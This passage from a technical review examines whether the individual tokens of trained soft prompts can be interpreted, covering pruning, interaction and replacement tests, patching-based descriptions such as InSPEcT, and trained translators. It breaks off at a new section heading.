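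Results for models with fixed weights are less favourable. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that in a single layer, under some assumptions, extra soft tokens don't always help. The proof uses two inputs that share a word. The shared word has the same query in both, so by He and colleagues' formula the soft tokens' average value is the same too. The soft tokens can pull the two outputs towards this average with different strengths, but they can't move them towards unrelated targets, and adding more tokens only changes the shared average.

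*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) removed the assumptions and showed that a one-layer model can reach only a small part of the possible pairs of outputs. It also proved that, in models of any depth, the number of input–output pairs a prompt can reliably store grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. This limit holds even when several tokens encode a task in complicated combinations.

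### When the mix varies

For a single query, one token could replace the whole prompt in a head. Several tokens can do more only if the weights $a_i$ change from query to query. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) analyses this in detail, changing the hidden vector of a token already in the text instead of adding prompt tokens. If everything else stays fixed and a technical condition holds, some change to that vector reproduces the head's output exactly.

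The same change also works for a different query if the two queries differ only in directions that don't affect the relative scores. Each additional prompt token can add a direction in which the queries must not differ. Zhu and Zhu tested this on OLMo 3 7B with 100 examples. As they added prompt tokens, a query could change in fewer directions without affecting the relative scores, and the matching errors tended to grow. The prompt tokens in this work represent ordinary text, so the experiment shows what several positions make possible, but not whether trained soft tokens use it.

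Petrov and colleagues measured how attention was distributed over the positions of trained prefixes and found that it stayed nearly the same whatever the input was. This suggests that different inputs don't rely on different prefix vectors. They suspect that each vector has to attract attention through its key and also supply a useful value, and that these two requirements conflict. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* that linking keys and values helps, because training then needs fewer examples.

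If the weights really are constant, only the average $\sum_i a_i u_i$ affects the words in that head, so one could choose nine of ten values freely and use the tenth to restore the average. The cancelling pair is a simple case. A method could decode all ten values correctly and still report mostly content that had no effect in that head.

More recent evidence suggests that the mix isn't always constant. Zhang and colleagues trained a 256-token mathematics soft prompt for a GPT-OSS model and measured how much closer it brought the model's next-word probabilities to those of the copy trained with reinforcement learning. They then blocked attention to the prompt from some positions. 80% of the improvement remained when only the words of the response could attend to the prompt, and 33% when only the words of the input could.

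They then averaged what the response words took from the prompt in one early layer of the first set-up, and gave every response word that same average. The remaining share of the improvement fell from 80% to 28%, which means that much of the effect depended on different words getting different information.

This result doesn't quite contradict Petrov and colleagues, because the averaging may also have removed differences in λ, the total attention from each word to the prompt. λ can vary even if the weights within the prompt are constant. The result also comes from one soft prompt and has no confidence intervals. If the weights do vary, some soft tokens could act mainly when the model is about to check a result and others when it is writing an equation, so they would have nearly separate functions. Zhang and colleagues averaged over the whole prompt, so their experiment can't show whether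 any token works like this.

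## What happens when tokens are removed, reordered or replaced?

The most direct way to find out what a single soft token does is to remove it and see what changes. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this with trained soft prompts in *XPROMPT*, mainly to improve their scores. They suspected that some tokens don't help with the task and that others make performance worse.

### Pruning a trained prompt

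They used three sizes of T5 model, Large (770 million weights), XL (3 billion) and XXL (11 billion), and seven of the eight SuperGLUE tasks. They followed four steps for each task.

1. Train 20 soft tokens by ordinary prompt tuning.
2. Give each token an importance score and remove the lowest-scoring ones.
3. Cut the vector of each remaining token into 16 equal pieces, score the pieces in the same way, and set the lowest-scoring ones to zero.
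4. Reset whatever is left to the values it had after step 1, and train it again.

To score the $i$-th token, they multiply its vector by a number $\gamma_i$, which is 1 if the token is present and 0 if it is gone. The score measures how strongly the loss $L(x)$ on an input $x$ reacts to a small change in $\gamma_i$, averaged over the training inputs:

$$I_i=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \gamma_i}\right|$$

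The absolute value discards the sign. If strengthening a token lowers the loss on half of the inputs and raises it just as fast on the other half, the token scores as high as one that lowers the loss at that rate on every input. A low score can identify a token with little effect on the model, but a very harmful token would score high. Keeping the sign wouldn't help much, because once training has converged, no small change to a token improves the average loss. A signed average would therefore be close to zero for every token, useful or not.

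In a preliminary test on three tasks with T5-XL, Ma and colleagues compared masking the low-scoring tokens with masking the same number of random ones. They took the result as a sign that some trained tokens lower the model's score. With the full procedure, the average score rose from 78.10 to 81.36 for T5-Large, from 86.36 to 89.32 for T5-XL and from 90.76 to 92.64 for T5-XXL.

What remains of the prompt is reported as a count of trainable numbers, not tokens. Each token in T5-XL has 2,048 numbers, split into 16 pieces of 128, and the whole prompt has 320 pieces. With these sizes, the count gives a range for how many tokens could be left.

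| Task (T5-XL) | Score before | Score after | Pieces kept, of 320 | Tokens kept, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 89.2 | 92.8 | 4 | 1 to 4 |
| CB (the same, with three answers) | 91.1 | 92.9 | 20 | 2 to 20 |
| WiC (does a word have the same sense twice?) | 74.3 | 77.0 | 20 | 2 to 20 |
| WSC (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 86.5 | 91.3 | 48 | 3 to 20 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 91.0 | 95.0 | 119 | 8 to 20 |
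| MultiRC (questions about a paragraph) | 84.9 | 87.3 | 216 | 14 to 20 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 87.6 | 89.0 | 228 | 15 to 20 |

The RTE prompt did better with only 512 of its 40,960 numbers, a quarter as many as in one ordinary token, than it did in full. BoolQ and MultiRC needed most of their pieces, so a few tokens are not always enough.

### What retraining hides

Despite these gains, the removed tokens may have been useful, or even essential, in the original prompt. The remaining tokens were trained again after the removal and could have learned to do what the removed ones did.

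Ma and colleagues ran three controls with T5-XL on three tasks. In the first, they removed random tokens and pieces of tokens before retraining. This did worse than removing the low-scoring ones, so extra training and a smaller prompt can't explain the whole gain. In the second, they kept only the parts that their method removes, which did worst of all. In the third, they trained a new prompt of the same length as the pruned one. On average, it did worse than both the randomly pruned prompts and the full prompt. The method seems to work partly because it starts with more tokens than necessary and keeps the ones that turned out well.

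They treat the poor result of the discarded parts as further evidence that harmful tokens exist, but parts that are weak on their own may do no harm alongside better ones. Showing harm requires putting a token back into a working prompt, changing nothing else, and seeing the score fall. The preliminary masking test comes closest to this, since it seems to involve no retraining.

Some of the gain probably also comes from selection. Ma and colleagues tried pruning rates from 10% to 90% and picked the best checkpoint using the same validation sets on which they reported scores. Some of these sets are tiny. CB has fewer than 60 validation examples, so T5-XL's improvement there is just one more correct answer.

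The results for other prompt lengths are more convincing because the differences are in the same direction in nearly every case. On four tasks with T5-XL, a pruned prompt that started with 10 tokens averaged 90.5%, while an unpruned prompt of 100 tokens averaged 89.9%. The longer prompt could in principle do everything the shorter one does, so its lower score must come from training rather than a lack of capacity.

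### Useful pieces inside a token

Ma and colleagues also tried the two kinds of pruning separately. On the same four tasks, T5-XL's average rose from 89.4% to 91.9% whether they removed only whole tokens or only pieces, and to 93.0% when they removed both. T5-Large's average rose from 77.9% to 81.9% with only whole tokens removed, 81.0% with only pieces removed and 82.8% with both.

Some parts of a token's vector were worth keeping and others weren't, and removing the less useful parts helped about as much as removing the less useful tokens. This is some evidence against the view that the token is the natural unit of a soft prompt, because if each token worked like a word, cutting out most of its vector should usually ruin it. The boundaries between tokens may just reflect how the model takes in its input, rather than a division in the prompt's content.

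But there is no more reason to think that the pieces are natural units than that the tokens are. Each piece is a block of neighbouring numbers, and the first layer's matrices mix all 2,048 numbers of a token anyway. A feature stored as a direction could run through all 16 pieces, in which case removing one piece would weaken many features slightly. The remaining numbers could also adapt to the gaps during retraining. The result is evidence against treating tokens as indivisible, but it doesn't show how they should be divided.

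### Redundant and complementary tokens

Even without retraining, deleting one token at a time can be badly misleading about what each token contributes. For example, suppose a model scores 50% on a task without a prompt and 90% with a prompt of two soft tokens. If either token alone is enough to reach 90%, deleting one changes nothing, so both appear useless. If the model stays at 50% unless both are present, deleting either one removes the whole gain, so each appears responsible for all of it.

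| | Neither | Only A | Only B | Both | Loss from deleting one | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 50 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 20 | −40 |
| Both are needed | 50 | 50 | 50 | 90 | 40 | 20 | +40 |

If either A or B is enough for the prompt's full 40-point gain, deleting just one changes nothing, and someone who tested each token this way would conclude that neither matters. If both are needed, deleting either one loses all 40 points, so the two losses add up to twice the full gain.

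Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a popular way to divide credit among tokens. We compute them by adding the tokens in every possible order and averaging how much each one contributes when it is added. Suppose tokens A and B together add 40 points. If either token is enough to get all 40, A contributes 40 when it is added first and nothing when it is added second. If both are needed, A contributes nothing when it is added first and 40 when it is added second. Its average is 20 in both cases. That may be a fair division of the credit, but it doesn't distinguish tokens that duplicate each other from tokens that only work together.

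The interaction term, which compares the joint gain with the sum of the separate gains, does tell them apart. It is 40 − 40 − 40 = −40 for the redundant tokens and 40 − 0 − 0 = +40 for the complementary ones. In a longer prompt, the corresponding test for tokens $i$ and $j$ uses the score $v$ of the full prompt $N$ and of three shortened ones:

$$J_{ij}=v(N)-v(N\setminus i)-v(N\setminus j)+v(N\setminus\{i,j\})$$

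Testing the removal of every token and every pair of tokens from a 20-token prompt takes 211 runs: one with the full prompt, 20 with one token missing and 190 with two missing. No retraining is needed. This would miss effects that appear only among three or more tokens, but testing all the subsets would take more than a million runs.

Methods that score each token separately can't detect these interactions. In the redundant case, A and B would both get low scores, and a method that removed both would reduce accuracy to 50%. Retraining might then repair the damage and hide the mistake. *Do We Really Need a Large Number of Visual Prompts?* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a score of this kind for soft prompts in image models. The score estimates the effect of deleting a token using only the slope of the loss, because the next term in the approximation would take too much memory. Adding up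 these estimates for two tokens assumes that the tokens don't interact.

Kim and colleagues also trained prompts of different sizes from scratch. On most datasets, half the usual number of tokens worked nearly as well. On one bird classification dataset, a tenth was enough (88.1% accuracy, compared with 88.5%), but on a task of locating a shape in an image, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 52.3%. Their models learn new tokens at every layer, so they are only roughly comparable to ordinary soft prompts. Also, a small prompt that does well shows only that the task needs few tokens. The tokens of a large prompt could still be complementary if training spread the task across them.

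Researchers have already applied Shapley values and interaction measures to written prompts. *TokenSHAP* (2024) estimates Shapley values for the tokens of a text prompt by comparing the model's response to part of the prompt with its response to the whole. *Prompt Valuation Based on Shapley Values* (2023) applies a similar method to sets of whole prompts. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) measures interactions among tokens and finds that those involving many tokens are the most sensitive to trivial edits, such as changing "Answer" to "ANSWER". There is no obvious obstacle to applying these methods to soft tokens.

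### The missing tests

Few if any published experiments seem to shuffle the tokens of a soft prompt trained on a text task, swap tokens between two such prompts, or delete tokens two at a time. This gap is surprising because much of the interpretation of soft prompts depends on what those experiments would show. Recent studies mostly change the whole prompt. For example, Janusko and colleagues compared trained prompts with untrained ones.

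The closest experiments use pairs of vectors that make a model reproduce a text in a single pass. Bondarenko and colleagues added noise to one vector of the pair and left the other unchanged. Accuracy fell as the noise grew from 5% to 100% of the vector's length, and four kinds of noise had similar effects. This suggests that the vector has to be roughly right, but calculating how the two vectors interact would also require adding noise to the other vector alone and to both at once. Mezentsev and Oseledets found that the arrangement of the two vectors matters a great deal. But they trained the vectors separately for each arrangement, so their results show what training can achieve with each one, not what happens when someone rearranges a finished prompt.

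*Anchor Behavior, Not Parameters* (2026) trains one soft prompt for a series of tasks and gives each of its tokens a weight that depends on the input. Weighting all the tokens was more accurate than selecting only a few. Across all tasks, the tokens were active about equally often, but they adapted to particular inputs, which the paper describes as specialisation. This is mild evidence that soft tokens can have different functions. However, the weighting is part of the training method, and ordinary prompt tuning doesn't use it.

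Anyone who runs the missing tests will have to choose how to remove a token. Cutting it out moves the later tokens to new positions. Multiplying it by zero, as in Ma and colleagues' formula, leaves a vector of zeros in its place. In the first layer, that vector's key is also zero, so its attention score is $e^0=1$ before T5 adds a term for position, and it takes attention away from other tokens while contributing nothing. Replacing the token with a random vector or the average of the other soft tokens would disturb the model in other ways. If a token seems important under only one of these methods, the method is probably the cause.

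Shuffling the tokens can also fail to show whether each one has its own meaning. *Unleashing the Power of Visual Prompting At the Pixel Level* (2022) points out that a common method for image models gives its learned tokens no information about position. If the model has no other way to tell positions apart, shuffling those tokens can't change its output, even if they encode the task only in combination.

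### A comparison with prompts made of real words

Tests of this kind are much more common for machine-generated text prompts. An optimiser chooses the tokens in these prompts together for one purpose, much as prompt tuning does with vectors, so the results may be relevant to soft prompts, but they can't show how soft tokens behave.

Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, used AutoPrompt to find four prompts of ten tokens each for RoBERTa-large, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On the CB dataset, shuffling the tokens reduced accuracy from 68.3% to 54.2%. Handwritten prompts lost only 2.4 points, but that comparison is unfair because the researchers had also trained the model's own weights in the handwritten case, and the trained model scored 94.6% with no prompt tokens. In the same tests on a second dataset,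 MNLI, the AutoPrompt prompts scored 37.7% before any changes, so accuracy could not fall much before reaching the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

The deletion results allow a rough test for interactions between tokens. Removing a single token lowered the CB score by 2.7 to 8.9 points, depending on its position. For the first seven tokens, these separate losses add up to 38.3 points, but removing all seven together lowered the score by only 10.7. For the last seven, the sum is 36.6 and the actual loss was 17.0. This pattern fits complementary tokens, which contribute less once one of them is missing. A more mundane explanation is that removing any token shifts the rest, and much of the damage from the shift happens only once. CB is also small enough for a few examples to change these figures noticeably.

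Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, built prompts that make a model continue a text as an ordinary sentence would. They removed each token in turn and measured how much the probabilities of the continuations changed. One token usually had a far larger effect than the rest, and in many models it was most often a punctuation mark. Ordinary sentences showed the same pattern. For one gibberish prompt that imitates a sentence from a children's story, removing the final full stop had an effect of 16.2, compared with 2.8 for the next most influential token, "Bee". The full stop carries no information about the story, so the size of a token's effect is not a measure of its meaning.

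In the most detailed study, *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) searched for ten-token prompts that make Pythia-6.9B produce one exact continuation, about eight tokens long. They analysed 208 of these prompts, first removing every token they could without changing the continuation. They could remove at least one token from 73% of the prompts, and about a fifth of all tokens overall. They could rarely remove the last token, because it has to lead naturally into the first word of the output. Soft tokens usually come before the input text, so none of them is in this position.

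Rakotonirina and colleagues then replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in turn. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Half had 15 substitutes or fewer, but the average was 303 because some had far more. They therefore distinguished two kinds of token.

- *Key tokens* have few substitutes, and these tend to be related in meaning. "Iran" can stand in for "Tehran", for instance.
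- *Fillers* have many substitutes, often with nothing in common, but the prompt fails if one deletes them without putting something else in their place.

Deleting a token changes the output whether it is a key token or a filler, so distinguishing the two requires a replacement test. If soft prompts contain fillers too, a method that assigns a meaning to every token will give fillers meanings they don't have, and these will look plausible because the tokens are necessary.

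Shuffling the pruned prompts produced output that had almost nothing in common with the original continuation. The overlap was 0.03 on the BLEU scale, where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.06 if the last token stayed in place. Shuffling ordinary English prompts gave a similar score, 0.02, even though English words have meanings of their own. The low scores therefore show that the order of the tokens carries information, but the individual tokens may carry some too.

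Other findings on order are mixed. *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) reports large drops in performance from shuffling five-token prompts that look like loose collections of keywords. It also reports that the prompts that transferred best to other models were less sensitive to order. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) compares optimised prompts with the ordinary sentences they imitate, and finds that which kind was less affected by shuffling depended on the model family.

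The best evidence for individual meaning comes from replacements that change the output only a little. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one gibberish prompt turned a phrase about the largest city in Arizona into one about the largest city in Canada. Rakotonirina and colleagues examined all the cases where exactly one word of the continuation changed, about 3% of the total. In 59% of these, the new prompt token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one. The same was true of the token it replaced in 48%. They conclude that these prompts work partly by combining the meanings of their parts. The tendency is weak and comes from a small, unusual subset of replacements. Unlike a soft token, "Toronto" also had a meaning before it was in the prompt, so the same experiment on a soft prompt could easily turn out differently.

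## Can the whole prompt be described when its tokens cannot?

Even if the tokens of a soft prompt can't be interpreted individually, the prompt's task could still be described in a sentence. Ramati and colleagues developed InSPEcT, a method that gets the model itself to produce such descriptions. It relies on patching, which means copying a model's internal vectors from one run into another to see what the second run produces.

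### From patching to task descriptions

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) describe the general technique in *Patchscopes*, where it normally copies the hidden vector of a single token. In one example, they ran the chat model Vicuna 13B on "Diana, Princess of Wales" and copied the hidden vector at the last token. They then ran a second prompt that listed a few names with short descriptions and ended with a placeholder, "x". They replaced the placeholder's hidden vector with the copied one and let the model continue. With a vector from the first two layers, the model wrote "Country in the United Kingdom", which fits Wales. With one from the fifth layer, it described the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and with one from the sixth, it described Diana herself. By the sixth layer, the vector at the last token evidently included information from the rest of the name.

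The second run has no access to the original text, so anything it produces specifically about Diana must depend on the copied vector. But the layers after the patch can also add knowledge. A vector that only identifies Diana is enough for the model to write about her marriage, so Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the vector may not contain everything in the output.

InSPEcT applies this to a soft prompt of *n* tokens.

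1. Run the model on the soft prompt alone, with no input text.
2. Save the hidden vectors at all *n* positions after one chosen layer.
3. Write a second prompt that lists a few unrelated tasks, such as "Identify the type of this email: spam or not spam", and ends with *n* placeholders.
4. Run the model on the second prompt. At a chosen layer, which can differ from the one in step 2, replace the hidden vectors of the placeholders with the saved ones, in the same order.
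5. Let the model continue the text.

The listed tasks set the format, so a successful run ends with a description of the soft prompt's task and its possible answers.

Ramati and colleagues used the same five classification tasks as the waywardness experiments but left TREC out of the results because the prompts did badly on it. For each task, they trained three prompts of each length (7, 14, 28 and 56 tokens), saved copies during training, and had the model describe each copy after each of three lists of example tasks. They gave each description two scores. Class Rate is the share of the task's labels that appear in the description. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with the closest of eight to ten reference descriptions, ignoring common words such as "the". Four graduate students rated 218 descriptions for accuracy, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with ROUGE-1.

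The best descriptions included every label and had a ROUGE-1 of 0.8 to 0.9. A 14-token prompt for film reviews, for example, was described as "Categorize the tone of a text as positive, negative, or neutral". Both scores rose with the prompt's accuracy on its task, and longer prompts generally produced better descriptions. Longer prompts also give the second run more vectors to work with, so their advantage doesn't necessarily mean that each token holds fewer features.

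The rise with accuracy is good evidence that the descriptions depend on the soft prompt, because the example tasks always came from the same small set. The labels also appeared when the researchers replaced the list of tasks with nothing, or with "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet". One film-review prompt then led the model to write about a reviewer who was very positive about a movie, although neither the labels nor the second prompt mentioned films.

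Class Rate is easy to satisfy, however. With an empty second prompt, one soft prompt for sorting news produced "World! Business! Technology! Entertainment! Sports!" and eight more topics. This output would get full marks because it includes all four correct labels.

### All tokens at once

The 2024 version of the paper, by Ramati and colleagues, tested two Llama models, and the published version added a model with 70 billion weights and the human ratings. Neither version compares InSPEcT with patching the tokens one at a time. InSPEcT's success with all the tokens together therefore doesn't show that single tokens are meaningless, since words that are readable individually can also form a readable sentence.

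If patching only the hidden vector from the fourteenth position produced the right description, the model might have collected the task there from the other soft tokens, as it collected Diana's name at the last token. To find out what the fourteenth soft token contributes by itself, one would also have to run it through the model without the others before copying its hidden vector.

A failure to describe the tokens one by one would also be ambiguous. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to reconstruct ordinary text from hidden vectors at its fifteenth layer. A standard copy of the model then answered factual questions from the reconstructed text. Across six kinds of fact, its accuracy averaged about 64% when the reconstruction used the hidden vectors of all the tokens and 26% when it used only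 one. Reading one vector lost most of the information even though the words in these texts have ordinary meanings. So a soft prompt that is easier to describe as a whole than token by token may be no different from a sentence. A better test of separability would check whether the descriptions of the single tokens, when combined, predict the description of the whole prompt.

### Biases in the descriptions

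Class Rate and ROUGE-1 compare a description with the task the researchers intended, but a soft prompt may have learned something else. The film-review prompts that Ju and colleagues trained also reacted to praise for food. A description that mentioned food would describe such a prompt more accurately but score lower on ROUGE-1.

Ramati and colleagues looked for shortcuts of this kind in prompts trained on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Some words in SNLI appear unusually often with one answer, as "outside" does with "follows". The researchers trained ten prompts of 14 tokens each and patched copies from each stage of training into a question about which features distinguish the answers. Early in training, words from a published list of these misleading cues became more common in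 the model's output, while other frequent words and randomly chosen words became rarer.

They then checked whether the cues biased the model's answers. For example, if "follows" is the right answer for 65% of the examples containing "outside" and the model gives that answer for 70% of them, the bias is 5 percentage points. The bias was generally positive when a cue appeared in the soft prompt's description and centred on zero when it didn't, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

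This is the most useful result for InSPEcT, because nobody could have learned about these biases from the task's instructions. But the p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the data come from repeated copies of only ten prompts and so aren't independent. The cue words and the bias could also both grow simply because training continues. One causal test would be to remove a cue from the soft prompt and check whether the bias shrinks. Ramati and colleagues suggest a similar test, which is to edit a description, convert it back into a soft prompt and measure the effect.

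They also use the descriptions to explain why accuracy on five-grade film reviews was only 50% to 60%. Many descriptions listed just "good", "bad" and "neutral", which suggested that the prompts had not learned the extreme grades. But with these prompts the model still answered "terrible" for 43.1% of the reviews with that grade, even though the descriptions omitted the word.

### A translator for soft prompts

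Kongsomjit and colleagues found that InSPEcT is extremely sensitive to the choice of the two layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 possible pairs, and most of them produce nonsense. Trying them all takes about 25 minutes per task on a fast graphics processor. A more basic problem is that the search scores candidates against a correct description, which somebody with an unfamiliar soft prompt doesn't have.

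They therefore trained a translator, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that takes 20 soft tokens as input and learns to write the description. This required many soft prompts with known tasks, so they built two collections.

- *Classification*: 5,500 small datasets, each with five related labels, such as "star, comet, galaxy, planet, nebula", and 100 sentences per label. Another language model wrote the labels and the sentences. The translator has to produce the list of labels.
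- *General*: 635 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public set that includes summarisation, question writing and translation. The translator has to produce the task's written instructions. It trained on 539 tasks, with ten paraphrases of each instruction, and the other 96 were for testing.

Each collection has its own translator. The table compares the classification translator with InSPEcT on the five familiar tasks and on the classification datasets kept for testing. F1 also reflects the share of labels found, but it penalises wrong extra words.

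| Soft prompts for | Labels found, translator | Labels found, InSPEcT | F1, translator | F1, InSPEcT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST-5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Subj | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| AGNews | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| TREC | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Classification test sets | 0.80 | 0 | 0.68 | 0 |

On the general test tasks, word overlap with the true instructions was 0.238 for the general translator and 0.143 for InSPEcT.

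InSPEcT scored zero on the classification test sets, which looks like a complete failure of the patch. For a soft prompt about five musical instruments, the model wrote "Identify the author of a given text: Shakespeare or Marlowe", which is nearly word for word one of the example tasks in InSPEcT's second prompt. The patch may have failed partly because Kongsomjit and colleagues used one pair of layers for the whole collection, chosen on 50 training examples, whereas they seem to have searched separately for each of the five familiar tasks. The translator is also sensitive to how soft prompts are trained. On those five tasks, the two methods read soft prompts from different training code, because each did worse on soft prompts from the other's code.

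### Descriptions as prompts

If a description helps a model do a task, it must contain something true about that task. Kongsomjit and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B with the descriptions of the 96 general test tasks and measured how much its outputs overlapped with the correct answers. The average overlap was 0.70 with the soft prompts and 0.22 with the translator's descriptions, or about 32% as much. InSPEcT's descriptions retained 13% of the soft prompts' overlap. Of the translator's descriptions, 84% did at least as well as a generic prompt that revealed nothing about the task, compared with 47% of InSPEcT's.

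The 32% understates the quality of the translation in one respect. On the training tasks, the original human-written instructions scored only about 0.24, so most of the gap between 0.22 and 0.70 would remain even if every translation were perfect. On the test tasks, a quarter of the translator's descriptions matched or beat the true ones.

The 32% figure is too high in other respects. It includes whatever the generic prompt would have scored anyway. The researchers also sampled ten descriptions for each task and kept the one that did best on the task's training examples. Without this selection, the translator scored 0.18, or about 26% of the soft prompts' performance, so some of the 32% came from labelled examples rather than the soft prompt.

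Ramati and colleagues had tried the same thing with a few of their accurate descriptions. Accuracy fell from 90% to 75% on film reviews, and from 96% to 62% on telling subjective from objective sentences. The second description was just a definition of the word "subjective", so it's surprising that it worked at all. The news description's 8.4% is far below the 25% expected from guessing. The model probably wasn't answering with the expected labels, so that score is a poor test of whether the description was true.

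### How much is guesswork?

If a soft prompt contained only the theme "musical instruments", a language model could get many of the labels right by listing the most common instruments. For the musical instruments prompt, the translator output "piano, violin, guitar, flute, drum, harp, cello, banjo", which includes all five correct labels and three that weren't in the dataset. The extra ones look like guesses, and some of the correct ones may be too. Kongsomjit and colleagues also found that the translator generalised better when the labels within each training dataset were closely related. They attribute this to the datasets being more realistic, but it would also happen if the translator had learned to complete themes.

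Theme completion can't fully explain the translator's results. One dataset had the labels "gps", "lidar", "braille", "sonar" and "radar", and the translator produced "model, google, braille, echolocation, sonar". Braille would be an unlikely guess from the topic of sensing technology alone. And a translator that ignored its input could never find 80% of the labels across hundreds of unrelated topics. The soft prompts must convey at least the topic, and sometimes particular labels.

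The general translator's mistakes suggest which parts of its descriptions come from the prompt and which are made up. For the prompt that classifies sentences as subjective or objective, it got both labels right but described the task as classifying Amazon food reviews. For a task about whether one sentence could be the result of another, it got the labels "plausible" and "not plausible" right but invented a story about plot holes. Labels probably survive translation best because the soft prompt has to make the model produce them. For the five-grade film reviews, even the labels were wrong ("INVITATION", "RETWEET" and "INFO"), but the description was as fluent as the others, so a reader has no way to tell the decoded parts from the invented ones.

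The translator also found the right labels in soft prompts that worked badly. One prompt for sorting sentences into pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow was only 41% accurate, but the translator named all five labels. Kongsomjit and colleagues see a conflict with InSPEcT, whose descriptions improved with accuracy. I don't think there is one, because InSPEcT's trend compares better and worse prompts for the same task, while the translator's tasks differ in difficulty. On a hard task, a prompt can convey the labels "pity" and "compassion" to a model that still can't tell the two apart.

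Kongsomjit and colleagues report no test with random soft prompts or with prompts swapped between tasks. Either test would show how well the translator scores when its input is uninformative. To measure theme completion, one could give a language model only the topic, in words, and count how many of the labels it guesses.

In an experiment with images, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* had Qwen3-VL describe training images with its soft tokens in place, condensed the descriptions into one written prompt, and tested that prompt without the soft tokens. The written prompt scored 12.5 on object detection, level with the best dedicated prompt search. As a control, the same procedure without any soft tokens scored 12.2. The soft tokens improved the written prompt on ten datasets and made it worse on the other ten, so the procedure accounts for nearly all of the translation's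 apparent success.

Li and colleagues found a similar problem with methods that describe the hidden vectors of ordinary text. Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% of their factual questions correctly from the text alone. A version trained to interpret hidden vectors did no better when given those vectors, and Patchscopes reached 38%. The researchers then taught a model facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods, which also had made-up names. Neither method recovered any of these facts from the model's hidden vectors. When they taught the facts only to the describing model, any right answer had to come from that model's own knowledge. The methods still gave the right answer 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the type of fact.

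Soft prompts are a more favourable case, because there is no source text from which the describing model could work out the task. The best evidence against pure guessing comes from Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They instructed a model to love a certain animal, had it continue number sequences, and trained 128-token soft prompts on the resulting numbers, which never mention the animal. When they asked the model to put the soft prompt into words, the result named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. A language model that wrote prompts after seeing examples of the numbers never named it. Scoring many candidate wordings against the data helped, but this could select the right animal only if a candidate already mentioned it. The wordings can also include inventions. In another experiment, a description that correctly conveyed flattery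 included irrelevant remarks about carbs.

### What a correct description leaves out

"Rate the toxicity of the reply from 1 to 5" would accurately describe one of the soft prompts that Janusko and colleagues trained to grade chatbot replies, but it would miss much of what the prompt does. Before any training, they gave Llama 3.1 8B a written scoring guide that defined all five toxicity scores, with 5 for polite replies. The model's agreement with human annotators, measured by Krippendorff's α, was −0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Reversing the model's scores, so that 1 became 5 and 2 became 4, raised α to 0.39. The model had partly used the scale upside down, even though the guide described the task correctly.

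With a trained soft prompt in front of the same guide, α averaged 0.75. Much of that improvement could come from correcting a reversed scale. The untrained Qwen models instead gave nearly every reply a 1 or a 2 for bias and toxicity, so their soft prompts had to spread the scores out.

Janusko and colleagues conclude that a soft prompt combines knowledge of the task, calibration of the scale and the habits of the annotators, who gave mostly 4s and 5s for toxicity but scores around 3 for bias. Their experiments couldn't separate the three. Removing the scoring guide didn't separate them either, because the guide explains both what toxicity is and how to use the scale.

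They also tried the toxicity prompts on ToxiGen, a set of short texts unrelated to online shopping and rated by different people. Three of the four untrained models had a negative α there, while the best soft prompt reached 0.62. The prompts had therefore learned more than how often the original annotators gave each score. This result doesn't isolate knowledge of toxicity either, because correcting the direction of the scale would also help on new texts.

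Training new soft prompts on the same replies with the scale reversed would separate the scale's direction from the prompt's other components. Training on ratings from stricter or more lenient annotators would separate out the annotators' habits. Researchers could then delete or swap tokens to see whether any of these components belongs to particular tokens.

Ramati and colleagues accept that "no single description can be considered fully faithful", mainly because the model's output is partly random, and they combine several descriptions to reduce the noise. Combining descriptions can't recover content missing from all of them, such as where an annotator draws the line between a 3 and a 4. Kongsomjit and colleagues' translator has the same limit because its training targets describe each task, not how the soft prompt solves it. If a soft prompt relies on a shortcut, its training target is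 still the official instruction, so the translator learns to leave the shortcut out.

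## When does a soft token acquire a meaning of its own?

A soft token is more likely to acquire a meaning that someone can state if training puts it where a word would normally go and uses it in many different sentences. Ordinary prompt tuning does neither, since its vectors always appear in the same place, in the same order, for one task. Several recent projects have changed these conditions and then prompted the model to describe what the learned vectors mean. This takes only a plain-text question, whereas InSPEcT requires copying hidden vectors.

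### Soft prompts inside a sentence

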